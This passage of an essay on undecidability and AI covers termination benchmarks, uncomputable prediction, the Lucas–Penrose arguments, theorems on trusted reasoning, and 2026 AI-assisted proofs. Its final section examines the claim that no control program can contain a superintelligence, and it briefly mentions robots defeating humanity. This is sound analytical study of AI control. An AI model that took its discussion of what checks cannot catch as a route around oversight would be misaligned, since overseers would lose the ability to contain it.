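A perfect score wouldn't conflict with the halting theorem, since a table of 2,328 stored answers would achieve it. Sultan and colleagues find it interesting that language models rival specialised tools on termination, which is undecidable, but still trail such tools on some decidable puzzles. They suggest that the choice of test problems may partly explain this. That seems right, since a problem can be undecidable even when a given selection of its cases is easy.

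A benchmark can measure how often a system is right on programs like those in the test. If the 2,328 programs were a random sample of some larger body of code and a system made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.13 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That rate would mean about 1,300 wrong verdicts in a million similar programs. The test gives no such estimate for other kinds of code, or for code written to fool the system.

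A verified ranking function or witness avoids this uncertainty. If the verifier is sound, the proof holds for that program, no matter how often the model that suggested it is wrong about others.

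## The argument that undecidability caps superintelligence

In September 2026, RBC-Ukraine, the news outlet behind the courier example, published a report that used the halting problem to argue that an all-powerful digital mind is impossible. It drew on an article in Futura, a French science publication. The argument has three steps:

1. Any AI system, however people build or train it, carries out a computation.
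2. No computation can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts.
3. So no AI system can solve every problem, whatever its speed or memory and however much it improves itself.

The argument's first step assumes the physical Church–Turing thesis, for which the evidence is good but inconclusive. If the thesis is true, the argument refutes any promise of a machine that will solve every problem.

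The report attributed that promise to futurists such as Ray Kurzweil and concluded that the halting problem refutes the "technological singularity", by which they meant a period of runaway progress driven by self-improving machines. But Kurzweil made a different claim in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He accepted that physics limits computation, but thought that within those limits machine intelligence could still become trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human civilisation. A machine could be that powerful and still be unable to decide halting. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also requires only that a machine greatly exceed human performance, not that it solve every problem.

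To rule out superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, the argument would also need the premise that nothing can greatly exceed human intelligence without solving undecidable problems.

### Wiedermann's hierarchy of minds

In 2012 the Czech computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann published an argument linking human intelligence to undecidable problems. He modelled minds as evolving interactive systems, which never have to finish, take in new input as they run, and can change their own programs. The changes don't have to come from any computation. They can work like the outside source described earlier, which supplies the number of n-bit programs that halt, so some of these systems can do more than any Turing machine.

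Wiedermann arranged these systems in an infinite hierarchy and argued that human-level intelligence lies no higher than a class of problems called Σ₂ ("sigma two"). He called any level above the human one superintelligent. Logicians classify problems by how many times "there is" and "for every" must alternate in stating them:

| Question about a program P | Exact form | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Has P stopped by step 1,000? | can be checked directly | decidable |
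| Does P ever stop? | there is a t such that P has stopped by step t | Σ₁ |
| Does P print only finitely many digits? | there is an n such that, for every t, P has printed at most n digits by step t | Σ₂ |

The last question asks whether P is circular in Turing's sense, and even a halting oracle can't answer it for every program.

A machine that Wiedermann designed with Jan van Leeuwen suggests why Σ₂ might suit a mind. Each of its states is either red or green. It runs forever, and it accepts an input if, from some point on, it stays green. To recognise a program P that prints only finitely many digits, the machine runs P, turning red whenever P prints a digit and green otherwise. If P prints only finitely many digits, the machine eventually stays green. It is then like a person who keeps changing their mind and finally settles on "yes", without ever being sure that the answer is final.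 Such machines can recognise exactly the problems in Σ₂.

Wiedermann then pointed out that Σ₂ contains problems whose difficulty grows faster than any computable function, as S(n) does. Exponential growth is computable, so exponentially growing computing power can never catch up with these problems. He inferred that such growth can't produce superintelligence either.

### From the model to real minds

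The inference about computing power is correct for the hardest problems in Σ₂, but applying it to people creates a dilemma. If human-level intelligence requires solving those problems, exponential growth in computing power couldn't produce human-level AI, let alone superintelligence. If it doesn't, a machine could overtake people without solving them.

The second possibility is much more likely. Wiedermann gives an upper bound on human intelligence, and an upper bound can be far above the thing it limits. The speed of light is an upper bound on how fast people can run, but a car can overtake a sprinter while moving far slower than light. Nobody has shown that people can decide halting for all six-state machines, let alone solve every problem in Σ₂. A person also lives for a finite time and gives finitely many answers, which a large enough lookup table could reproduce.

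The extra power in Wiedermann's model comes from information that no program can generate. There is no evidence that brains receive such information and use it to answer undecidable questions. If the environment did provide it, a computer with sensors might be able to receive it too.

Wiedermann's definition of superintelligence also differs from Bostrom's. A machine that did a century of human science in an afternoon would meet Bostrom's definition, but it would meet Wiedermann's only if it could also solve problems from a higher class.

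### The ideal predictor is uncomputable

Undecidability also affects prediction, which is closer to what people usually mean by intelligence. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them with a loop. For a record of a million coin tosses, almost certainly no program much shorter than the record can print it.

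No program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, we could use it in this program:

```
for each text x, in order of length:
    if K(x) > 1,000,000:
        print x and stop
```

Suppose the whole program, including the part that computes K, is 10,000 bits long. It prints a text that supposedly has no program of a million bits or fewer, which is a contradiction. If the part that computes K is longer than a million bits, we can raise the threshold, since each digit added to the threshold lengthens the program by only a few bits.

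In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff used program length to define an ideal method of prediction. In his method, M(x) is the chance that a universal machine's output begins with x when its program is a series of random coin tosses. Each k-bit program that produces such output adds 2⁻ᵏ to this chance, so a 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one. The method then compares M(x0) with M(x1) to find how likely the next bit after x is to be 0 or 1.

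The method's total expected error is bounded, even over an endless sequence. If a program of k bits can calculate the true probabilities of the data, the expected sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities is at most about 0.35k, plus a fixed constant. The predictions must therefore become very accurate for any computable source.

No program can match this. For any computable predictor, we can write a second program that runs the predictor to find which bit it rates as more likely to come next, prints the other bit, and repeats. Its output is computable, so Solomonoff's method would eventually learn it, but the predictor gets every bit wrong. The construction is the same as for q, with predictions in place of answers about halting.

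In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. His ideal agent, AIXI, considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is uncomputable too, but Hutter described a computable version that considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps. It needs roughly t × 2ˡ steps for each decision, so it is impractical even with a 100-bit limit.

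More restricted versions do run. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues replaced the set of all programs with a family of simple prediction trees, and sampled possible futures instead of calculating them all. Without being told the rules, their agent learned noughts and crosses, a small form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze.

Some of Solomonoff's guarantee survives such restrictions. A predictor that starts with equal weight on N computable predictors and updates the weights by Bayes' rule does almost as well as the best of them on any sequence. It needs at most log₂N more bits in total to encode the data, or about 20 bits for a million predictors. But it loses any guarantee about sources that none of the N predictors describes well.

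AIXI is therefore an ideal that no computer can reach. People can't carry out its calculations either, so we can't tell from a machine's distance from AIXI whether the machine is above or below human level.

### Language models that must be wrong about something

In 2024 Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli used the diagonal argument to prove that language models must "hallucinate", which they defined as giving an answer that differs from the correct one. Their proof applies to any collection of models that a program can list as model 1, model 2 and so on. They number all possible prompts in the same way and define the correct answer to prompt n as the first text that none of the first n models gives in reply. A program can calculate this answer because each model always replies and only the first n models need to be checked. Each model is therefore wrong about the prompt with its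 own number and every later prompt, so model 5 is wrong from prompt 5 onwards.

The list can include every stage of a model's training, so further training of that kind doesn't help. But the "correct" answers come from an artificial function built to disagree with the models. The theorem doesn't show that a model must be wrong about arithmetic, medicine or any other subject people ask about.

Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues replied in 2025 that enough good training data can still make the probability of hallucination as small as we like. Their result is compatible with the theorem because any probability distribution over prompts gives nearly all its weight to finitely many of them, and a model can be right about those while being wrong about infinitely many others. The data needed could be enormous, but that is a practical difficulty rather than a limit on what can be computed.

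Adam Kalai and colleagues replied differently that year, pointing out that a model can avoid false answers by admitting that it doesn't know. In Xu and colleagues' definition, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever the correct answer is something else. But for most users, that answer is a much less serious failure than an invented fact, just as an "unknown" from a termination checker is safer than a wrong verdict.

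### What it takes to exceed people

The limits on computation apply to people as well as machines, unless human minds are exempt, as some philosophers claim. If both face the same limits, those limits alone can't give people an advantage. Chess programs beat every human player, even though they can't compute anything that a person with unlimited time and paper couldn't.

The qualification about time and paper matters because two systems that could compute the same things with unlimited resources can still differ greatly in what they can do in a limited time. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen imagines an ant that could perhaps work out human civilisation if it had billions of years and galaxies of notebooks, which no ant will ever have.

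Most useful tasks are also finite, and they rarely need a perfect answer. Branwen notes that programs have solved the courier's problem exactly for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007, programmers had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. RBC-Ukraine's *8 квадриллионов лет на проверку* ("8 quadrillion years to check"), a later article from the same outlet, accepts much of this. It explains that delivery companies take seconds to find routes within a few per cent of the best, and that better AI models make more accurate approximations without changing the laws of mathematics.

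### Hard problems still slow a powerful mind

A more modest argument relies on intractability instead. Even if machines can overtake people, hard problems might keep them from getting very far ahead. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Branwen quotes at length, argues that designing a better mind is probably one of these problems. If the work required grows faster than the intelligence it produces, self-improvement slows down.

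One of Naam's readers, Paul Baumbart, tested this with a spreadsheet. Suppose a design team of level 1 can build a system of level 2. Each system then designs the next, doing work in proportion to its own level, with the same hardware and the same amount of time. If a mind of level x takes x² units of work, the team could do 4 units, so the first system can do 8 and builds a successor of level √8, or about 2.83. The results depend heavily on how fast the work grows:

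| Work needed for level x | First system | Second | Third | Fourth | Long-term result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | grows without limit |
| x² | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | approaches 4 |
| eˣ (exponential) | 2 | 2.69 | 2.99 | 3.10 | approaches about 3.15 |

Naam is more pessimistic about x², estimating that the first system could design only one 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. His estimate assumes that the original team could build only a system as intelligent as itself, although the team had just built one twice as capable.

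Even in the exponential row, the process ends with a system about three times as capable as the whole team that started it, so the model limits runaway growth but doesn't keep machines at human level. The model also holds hardware fixed, which Branwen considers unrealistic for a system intelligent enough to acquire more. Ten times the hardware would raise the x² limit from 4 to 40, but the exponential limit only from about 3.15 to 6.1, so Naam's argument would still be fairly strong if designing minds were that hard. Nobody knows which row, if any, resembles real AI research.

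Branwen also objects that complexity theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, whereas a system can often use approximations, gamble with randomness or change the problem. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 accurately predicted the shapes of many proteins without solving the general problem of protein folding, which Naam mentions as a task that can be exponentially hard. Branwen adds that a small advantage can have large effects when rewards go to whoever comes first, or when each success makes the next one easier. Branwen also quotes Aaronson's remark that robots wouldn't need to solve every hard problem quickly to defeat humanity, since they would "merely need to be smarter than us".

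Still, some tasks would be impractical for any mind. Trying every possible 128-bit encryption key at 10¹⁸ keys a second would take about 11 trillion years, and nobody knows a much better attack on a well-designed cipher. An intelligent attacker would probably get the secret without breaking the cipher, by stealing the key or tampering with the computer. Branwen gives a long list of such methods used by the US National Security Agency.

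Much of this hardness is also unproved. The exponential time hypothesis, for example, is the conjecture that the number of steps any method needs to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the number of variables. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI released the argument for experts to study. If it is correct, some tasks may be easier than computer scientists assumed, though they could still be hard. The time hierarchy theorem would still hold, so no mind could solve every decidable problem quickly in every case.

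### The mathematical claims of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, two AI companies and their collaborators announced results on some of the most famous questions in mathematics. Two of these, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The results are at different stages of verification.

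The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) presents a proof that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force, which the official problem allows. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the argument in 88 hours, and a second system translated it into Lean in another 17. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

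Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that people still have to confirm that the statement in a Lean file is the one mathematicians had in mind. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge also reported that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't match its written paper. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does contain a solution.

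On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who helped produce the second proof about Hilbert's tenth problem and is now at Anthropic, claimed a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force. The result is still only a claim, and Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported within about a week that the proof depended on a numerical certificate the two had not yet released.

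The evidence for the Riemann hypothesis is much stronger. On the same day, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. A day later, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its main mathematics library, certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ran several independently written proof checkers on an exported copy, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

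The certificate covers the classical Riemann hypothesis, although Alpöge also claims a more general result. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, as of early December, no journal had published a complete human-readable account, and the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was excited by the proof but noted that nobody fully understood it yet.

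If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, the 744-state machine that halts only if the hypothesis is false will run for ever. The proof would then settle one case of the halting problem, as a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would, but the general problem would remain undecidable.

The halting theorem also leaves the most room for progress in finding proofs. A very slow program could list every possible Lean proof in order of length and stop when it reached one of the Riemann hypothesis. If Alpöge's proof is correct, that program would eventually stop, though it might run for longer than the stars will last, and Claude and Alpöge found a proof far sooner. But if the axioms neither prove nor refute a statement, a search for a proof or refutation from them never ends, however intelligent the searcher is.

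These results show that a problem's past difficulty can be a poor guide to when it will be solved. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The results don't show that superintelligence is near. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind them doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

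## The argument that human minds escape the limit

The program g searches a formal system for a proof that g never halts, and halts if it finds one. No sound, checkable system can prove that its own g never halts, but we proved it from outside the system. Some philosophers conclude that human mathematicians can do something that no machine can, not even the most powerful AI.

The best-known version of the argument comes from the Oxford philosopher John Lucas (a different Lucas from the one who traced the name "halting problem"). Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, based it on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In terms of halting, it has three premises and two conclusions:

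1. A machine follows a finite set of rules, so the arithmetical statements it can assert are exactly those that some checkable system proves.
2. If that system is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, its program g never halts, but the machine can't assert this.
3. A human mind can see that this g never halts.
4. So the mind can do something the machine can't, and the mind isn't that machine.
5. The same goes for every consistent machine, so the mind isn't a machine at all.

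This restatement is fair because Lucas (2003) remarks in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies directly to machines, though he preferred Gödel's.

Adding the missing statement as an axiom only produces a new machine with a new g, even if the machine keeps adding such axioms automatically. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must name a particular machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas then finds something that machine can't do.

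Turing had already replied to an argument of this kind in 1950. He pointed out that people often give wrong answers too, and that outdoing one machine is a "petty triumph" because nobody could outdo all machines at once. Lucas answers that he is asking whether minds and machines are the same, and that even one trivial difference would settle the question. He is right, so the argument depends on whether people can see that the machine's g never halts.

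People also have blind spots. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so if he is consistent, he can't assert it, and the sentence is true. Other people and computers can assert it consistently, but this hardly shows that computers have an insight Lucas lacks.

### Seeing that the statement is true

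A consistent system can prove that if it is consistent, its g never halts, but it can't prove that it is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that if a sound system captures our own reasoning, we should expect to be in the same position. To assert that our own g never halts, we would need some reason to believe that we are consistent, and Gödel's theorem doesn't supply one. The logician Gottlob Frege believed his axioms for arithmetic were consistent until Bertrand Russell told him in 1902 that they led to a contradiction. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that its own g never halts, so its g finds that proof and halts. Anyone who had trusted Frege's axioms and applied Lucas's method to them would have wrongly concluded that the system's g never halts.

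Lucas accepts that his argument requires the machine to be consistent. He reasons that if somebody claims a machine is his equal, the machine is consistent provided that he is, so he has to know that he is consistent himself. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes that they withdraw once they notice them, whereas an inconsistent system would prove every statement. This is a good reason to think that people don't resemble such a system, but it can't rule out a contradiction that nobody has noticed yet.

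Lucas also argued that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out, we might have to assume it and still be inconsistent. Lucas finally replies that although a consistent machine can't prove its own consistency, a mind that isn't a machine might be able to establish its own by informal reasoning. That may be so, but he is then assuming that the mind isn't a machine, which is what he set out to prove.

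### A machine that can't identify its own program

Even if we knew that we were consistent, we couldn't write down our own g without also knowing which system we are. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that a system as complex as a human mind might be beyond human understanding. Lucas's argument would then show only that either we aren't machines or we can't tell which machine we are.

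Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. Chalmers undermines this answer by pointing out that a person who learned from a brain scan that their reasoning matched a system F would be using information from outside F. A machine with the same scan could also go beyond what F proves by itself, so the person could be a machine without contradiction.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), using Turing's theorem. Suppose mathematicians follow a program A, which stops only when it has established that a given program never halts when run on its own text. If A is never wrong, then A runs forever on its own text, because stopping would mean it had established that it never stops. We can follow this reasoning, so we know something that A can't establish. Penrose thought A couldn't be too complicated for us to check,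 because mathematicians reduce every proof to simple, obvious steps. But a proof can have simple steps even if the brain process that found it is too complicated for anyone to survey.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose drew a more careful conclusion, that mathematicians don't rely on any algorithm they can know to be sound. Chalmers agrees, and Penrose (1996) notes that none of his nine critics in the journal *Psyche* disputed it. Penrose and his critics disagree about whether mathematicians could follow a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound.

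Penrose finds this far-fetched. He argues that we could write the algorithm as axioms and rules, and would surely accept each of them. Chalmers replies that the algorithm might be a simulation of an entire brain. Some system of axioms and rules has the same output as that simulation, but its rules could be as hard to assess as the brain itself.

Penrose also doubts that evolution could have produced such an algorithm. The algorithm would have to settle questions that ZF can't, and these had no bearing on our ancestors' survival. He thinks that evolution favoured a general capacity for understanding instead. That seems likely, but it doesn't show that the capacity is uncomputable. He argues further that if engineers built a robot mathematician, they would know the procedures that produced it, even if the result was too complicated to follow. But knowing how a network was trained doesn't tell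 us whether all its answers are right.

Another objection is that mathematicians are not sound. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, pointed to Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which contained a mistake that nobody found until 1890. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such errors, and asked how mere computers could get ever closer to an ideal that is beyond computation. But the simple program described earlier does this by assuming that every program runs for ever and changing its answer for any that stops. So the ability to correct mistakes doesn't require anything uncomputable, unless it comes with certainty that no mistakes remain.

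### Certainty about one's own soundness

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that doesn't require anyone to inspect the algorithm. Penrose calls it the book's central new argument and was surprised that nearly all his critics had missed it:

1. Suppose that a system F captures every method of mathematical proof available to me. For short, "I am F".
2. My methods are sound. So if I am F, then F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added axiom "I am F".
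3. It follows that the g belonging to F′ never halts.
4. I reached this conclusion by assuming that I am F. Since F′ contains the same assumption, it should be able to reach the same conclusion.
5. But no sound system can prove this about its own g. So I am not F, whichever system F is.

Feferman, in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, corrected some technical slips in the account of Gödel's theorem in Penrose's book. Penrose accepted the corrections, which do not change his argument here. Chalmers at first found no obvious flaw in the argument, but he came to think the problem is its assumption that we know our own methods are sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction even if we are not machines.

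To show this, Chalmers uses a statement G that amounts to "I do not believe G". If I believed G, I would notice that I believed it, and I would also believe that I didn't. So if I am consistent, I don't believe G, and G is true. Now suppose I am certain that I am consistent. I can then conclude that G is true, so I believe it, and I have contradicted myself. This reasoning does not assume that the mind is a computer, so any mind that reasons this way and is certain of its own consistency will contradict itself.

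Penrose replied that the contradiction arises only if the mind is allowed to hold beliefs about anything. He restricted the argument to statements that a particular program never halts. A being that asserted every true statement of this form and no false ones could trust itself without contradiction, because "I do not believe G" isn't a statement of that form. The being would not be a machine, since it would work like a halting oracle.

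This example shows that one conceivable kind of mind could be certain of its own soundness, but not that human minds are of that kind. A sound machine that could prove its own soundness could also prove that its own g never halts, which is impossible. So either human mathematicians have a certainty that no sound machine could have, or they are sound but can't prove it. Penrose argues for the first option on the grounds that mathematicians trust their methods, and that all of science would collapse if those methods were fundamentally unsound. But people can have excellent reasons to trust a method or a machine without a proof that it can never fail.

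In 1998 the computer scientists Geoffrey LaForte, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford made a related criticism, arguing that Penrose's reasoning depends on switching between precise and imprecise senses of key terms such as "know". Mathematicians know in the everyday sense that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but that doesn't give them the unassailable knowledge of all their own methods that Penrose's argument requires.

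### Uncomputable physics in the brain

If brains are physical and do something uncomputable, then some physical process must be uncomputable. Penrose looks for such a process in quantum theory. A quantum system can be in a combination of several states, but a measurement reveals only one of them. Penrose proposes that these combinations are unstable because of the way gravity shapes space and time, so they collapse into one state even if nobody measures them.

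Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that quantum states collapse in this way in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. An uncomputable law might determine which state results, and that state might then alter the strength of connections between nerve cells. In 1996 Penrose acknowledged that nobody had yet discovered the physical theory this would require and that his reasons for expecting it to be uncomputable were far from conclusive.

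The physicist Stanley Klein objected that the brain is too warm and its proteins too floppy for quantum effects of this kind. Penrose agreed that it was hard to see how a delicate quantum state could survive in the microtubules or spread from one nerve cell to another. He thinks physics needs a new theory anyway, for reasons unrelated to minds. But as Chalmers remarks, a reader who rejects the argument from Gödel's theorem has little reason to think the brain uses uncomputable physics.

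The diagonal argument also works for machines with oracles, so if it shows that minds exceed Turing machines, it should also show that they exceed machines with a halting oracle, machines with an oracle for 0″, and so on. Penrose accepts this consequence, but it is hard to reconcile with the evidence, since a halting oracle could settle at once whether Antihydra halts and no mathematician has managed to.

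### Gödel's either-or conclusion

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded that at least one of two things is true. Either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are "absolutely unsolvable" problems about polynomial equations, which no human reasoning could settle. He published no claim that his theorem proves minds aren't machines.

To see why, suppose that some machine can prove exactly the mathematical truths that people could ever prove, and nothing false. Its g never halts, but neither the machine nor any person could prove this. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem shows how to turn "g never halts" into the statement that a particular equation has no solution. That statement would be true, but nobody could ever prove it.

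According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas thought Gödel clearly rejected the idea that some problems are unsolvable, and therefore believed that minds surpass machines. But Gödel didn't claim to have proved this. Penrose reports that Gödel seemed unable to rule out a "theorem-proving machine" equal to human mathematical understanding. People might even discover such a machine through experience, but could never prove it sound.

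### Accurate, trusted and human-level

A recent theorem about AI is narrower. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the computer scientists Rina Panigrahy of Google Research and Vatsal Sharan of the University of Southern California claim that if a machine is never wrong and people trust it, people can always solve some problem that the machine can't. They don't argue that people can outdo every machine. For the 2026 FORC conference, they replaced "safe" and "artificial general intelligence" with less sweeping terms.

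| Term in 2025 | Term in 2026 | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Accurate | The system answers every question correctly or abstains |
| Trusted | Trusted | Some group of people assume that the system is accurate |
| Artificial general intelligence | Human-level reasoning | Whenever a person has a provably correct answer, the system has some chance of giving it too |

Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no system can have all three properties. Take a system A that judges whether programs are well-behaved, meaning that they stop on every input. In the simplest case, A always replies and always gives the same reply to the same question. The proof uses this program, which contains A and has access to its own text:

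```
program godel:
    if A(text of godel) is "well-behaved":
        loop for ever
    otherwise: stop
```

This is the program q built from a sound checker, so an accurate A can't answer "well-behaved", and the program stops. The argument adds that anyone who trusts A to be accurate can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program is well-behaved, an answer that A can never give.

A might also answer at random or sometimes run forever. To cover these cases, Panigrahy and Sharan use a program that takes two inputs, the text of a program P and a record of a possible run of A on P. If the record is genuine and ends with "well-behaved", their program runs P on the same two inputs and puts the word "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise, it stops. If A is accurate, P must stop whenever such a record exists, so their program always stops too. But if A had even a small chance of calling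 their program well-behaved, the program could be given its own text and the record of that run. It would then have to return its own output with "Not" in front, which is impossible.

They also prove a version with a time limit. For any limit of T steps, they construct a program that stops only if A answers that it won't stop within T steps. If A gave this answer well before the limit, the program would stop in time and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore has to abstain unless it runs for almost T steps. A person who trusts A needs only a few lines to prove that the program doesn't stop within the limit.

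These short human proofs all depend on A being accurate. If it isn't, the conclusion may be false too, since an A that wrongly answers "well-behaved" sends the program `godel` into an endless loop. So the person has proved only that if A is accurate, the program is well-behaved, and A could prove that same conditional statement.

A second machine, B, can also solve the problem if it is given the text of the program and the assumption that A is accurate. It can then repeat the human argument and answer "well-behaved". Panigrahy and Sharan point out that any improved system has a self-referring program of its own, and this applies to B. But a third machine that assumes B is accurate can settle B's program. At every stage, any person or machine that has the extra assumption and isn't the system that the program consults can settle the program.

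Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their theorem from the claims of Lucas and Penrose because the theorem applies only to systems that are accurate and trusted. They say they don't aim to show that human reasoning is superior, and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Under their definition, a system falls short of human-level reasoning if there is even one question that a person can answer and it can't. A system could therefore fail this test and still outperform people at almost everything else.

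The theorem shows that an accurate system can't state every conclusion its users could draw from trusting it. Giving A the assumption that it is accurate wouldn't help, because if A used it to answer "well-behaved", the program would loop and the assumption would be false. The users can give the assumption to B instead, but if they are wrong about A, B may be wrong too.

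## The argument that no superintelligence can be certified safe

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the halting theorem to argue that no program could reliably tell whether a superintelligence was about to harm people. The argument doesn't depend on how such a system would work. The paper treats it as a program R that takes the state of the world as its input D and acts on the world according to its output.

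They call the system containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. They split this job between two programs. `harm(R, D)` decides whether running R on D would harm humans, and `control(R, D)` blocks the run if it would and allows it otherwise. Writing `control` is easy once `harm` exists, so their proof is about `harm`.

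### Why no program can decide harm

The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. It uses this program:

```
program haltharm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm humans
```

T is a Turing machine, which only reads and writes symbols on its own tape, so running it harms nobody. The last line stands for some action that harms people and takes a finite time. The program therefore does harm exactly when T halts on I. If `harm` existed, we could run it on `haltharm` with any T and I, and its output would solve the halting problem. So `harm` cannot exist. This is the earlier proof about printing a 7, with a harmful act in place of the printing.

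The theorem only rules out a checker that works for all programs, and nobody would build `haltharm` on purpose. To connect the theorem to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate any program on any input, that D can contain any such program and input, and that R's language includes an instruction that harms humans. R could then behave like `haltharm`, with D determining which program it runs first. Even though R is one fixed program, no checker could decide for every D whether R does harm.

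But the ability to simulate any program isn't enough for this. Consider a second program:

```
program simulate(T, I):
    run T on I
    print the result
```

It can also run any program on any input, yet anyone who reads it can see that it contains no instruction to harm people. Whether a system will do harm becomes undecidable only if its harmful acts depend on the results of arbitrary simulations. Somebody might use the printed result to do harm, but that depends on people and the world as well as on the computation.

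### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The paper received a lot of press coverage, some of which took it to show that every complex AI system will have unintended consequences. In February 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is completely predictable.

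CSER also rejects the added assumption, because engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want to solve aren't arbitrary, and a capable system would presumably choose subroutines that are likely to finish and be useful. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but we don't conclude that people are unpredictable in principle.

This is a good reply to the theorem, but builders still have the difficult job of producing a system that somebody can check. A subroutine that is likely to help may also do harm. CSER accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences and calls this a great potential source of risk.

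### A check that may refuse

The definition of containment requires the check to allow everything harmless as well as block everything harmful. If we drop the first requirement, the check can rely on a proof, supplied by the system's builders, that running R on D is harmless. The check allows the run if the proof is valid and refuses it otherwise. Checking a proof takes a finite time, so the check always gives an answer. If the proof system is sound and the definition of harm is right, the check never allows a harmful run.

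A sound check must refuse some harmless runs. For example, `haltharm` is harmless if T never halts on I, but any sound check, like the sound halting checkers, must fail to recognise infinitely many such cases. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem of this kind for programs that decide what AI agents may do.

Alfonseca and colleagues write that, at best, we would have to accept a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. A check that may refuse runs can be designed so that its only errors are refusals of harmless ones. Refusing every run would be safe but useless. The theorem doesn't determine how many useful actions a check would refuse, which depends on how easy the system is to reason about.

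### Would checkable programs be too weak?

Alfonseca and colleagues expected the objection that engineers can limit themselves to programs they know how to check. They reply that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. A superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They think machines would need all of this to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

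Not every program written in a general-purpose language is hard to check. The seL4 team wrote their kernel in C and still proved it correct. Restrictions can also limit a program's usefulness less than they seem to. We could add a counter that stops any program after 10³⁰ steps, and nobody would wait longer than that for advice on an epidemic.

The stronger part of the argument concerns the system's size and the variety of its inputs. Even a kernel as small as seL4 took years to verify, and nobody has proved anything comparable about a system that could plan the response to an epidemic. This is good evidence that such a proof would be difficult, but it comes from the current state of engineering, not from the halting theorem.

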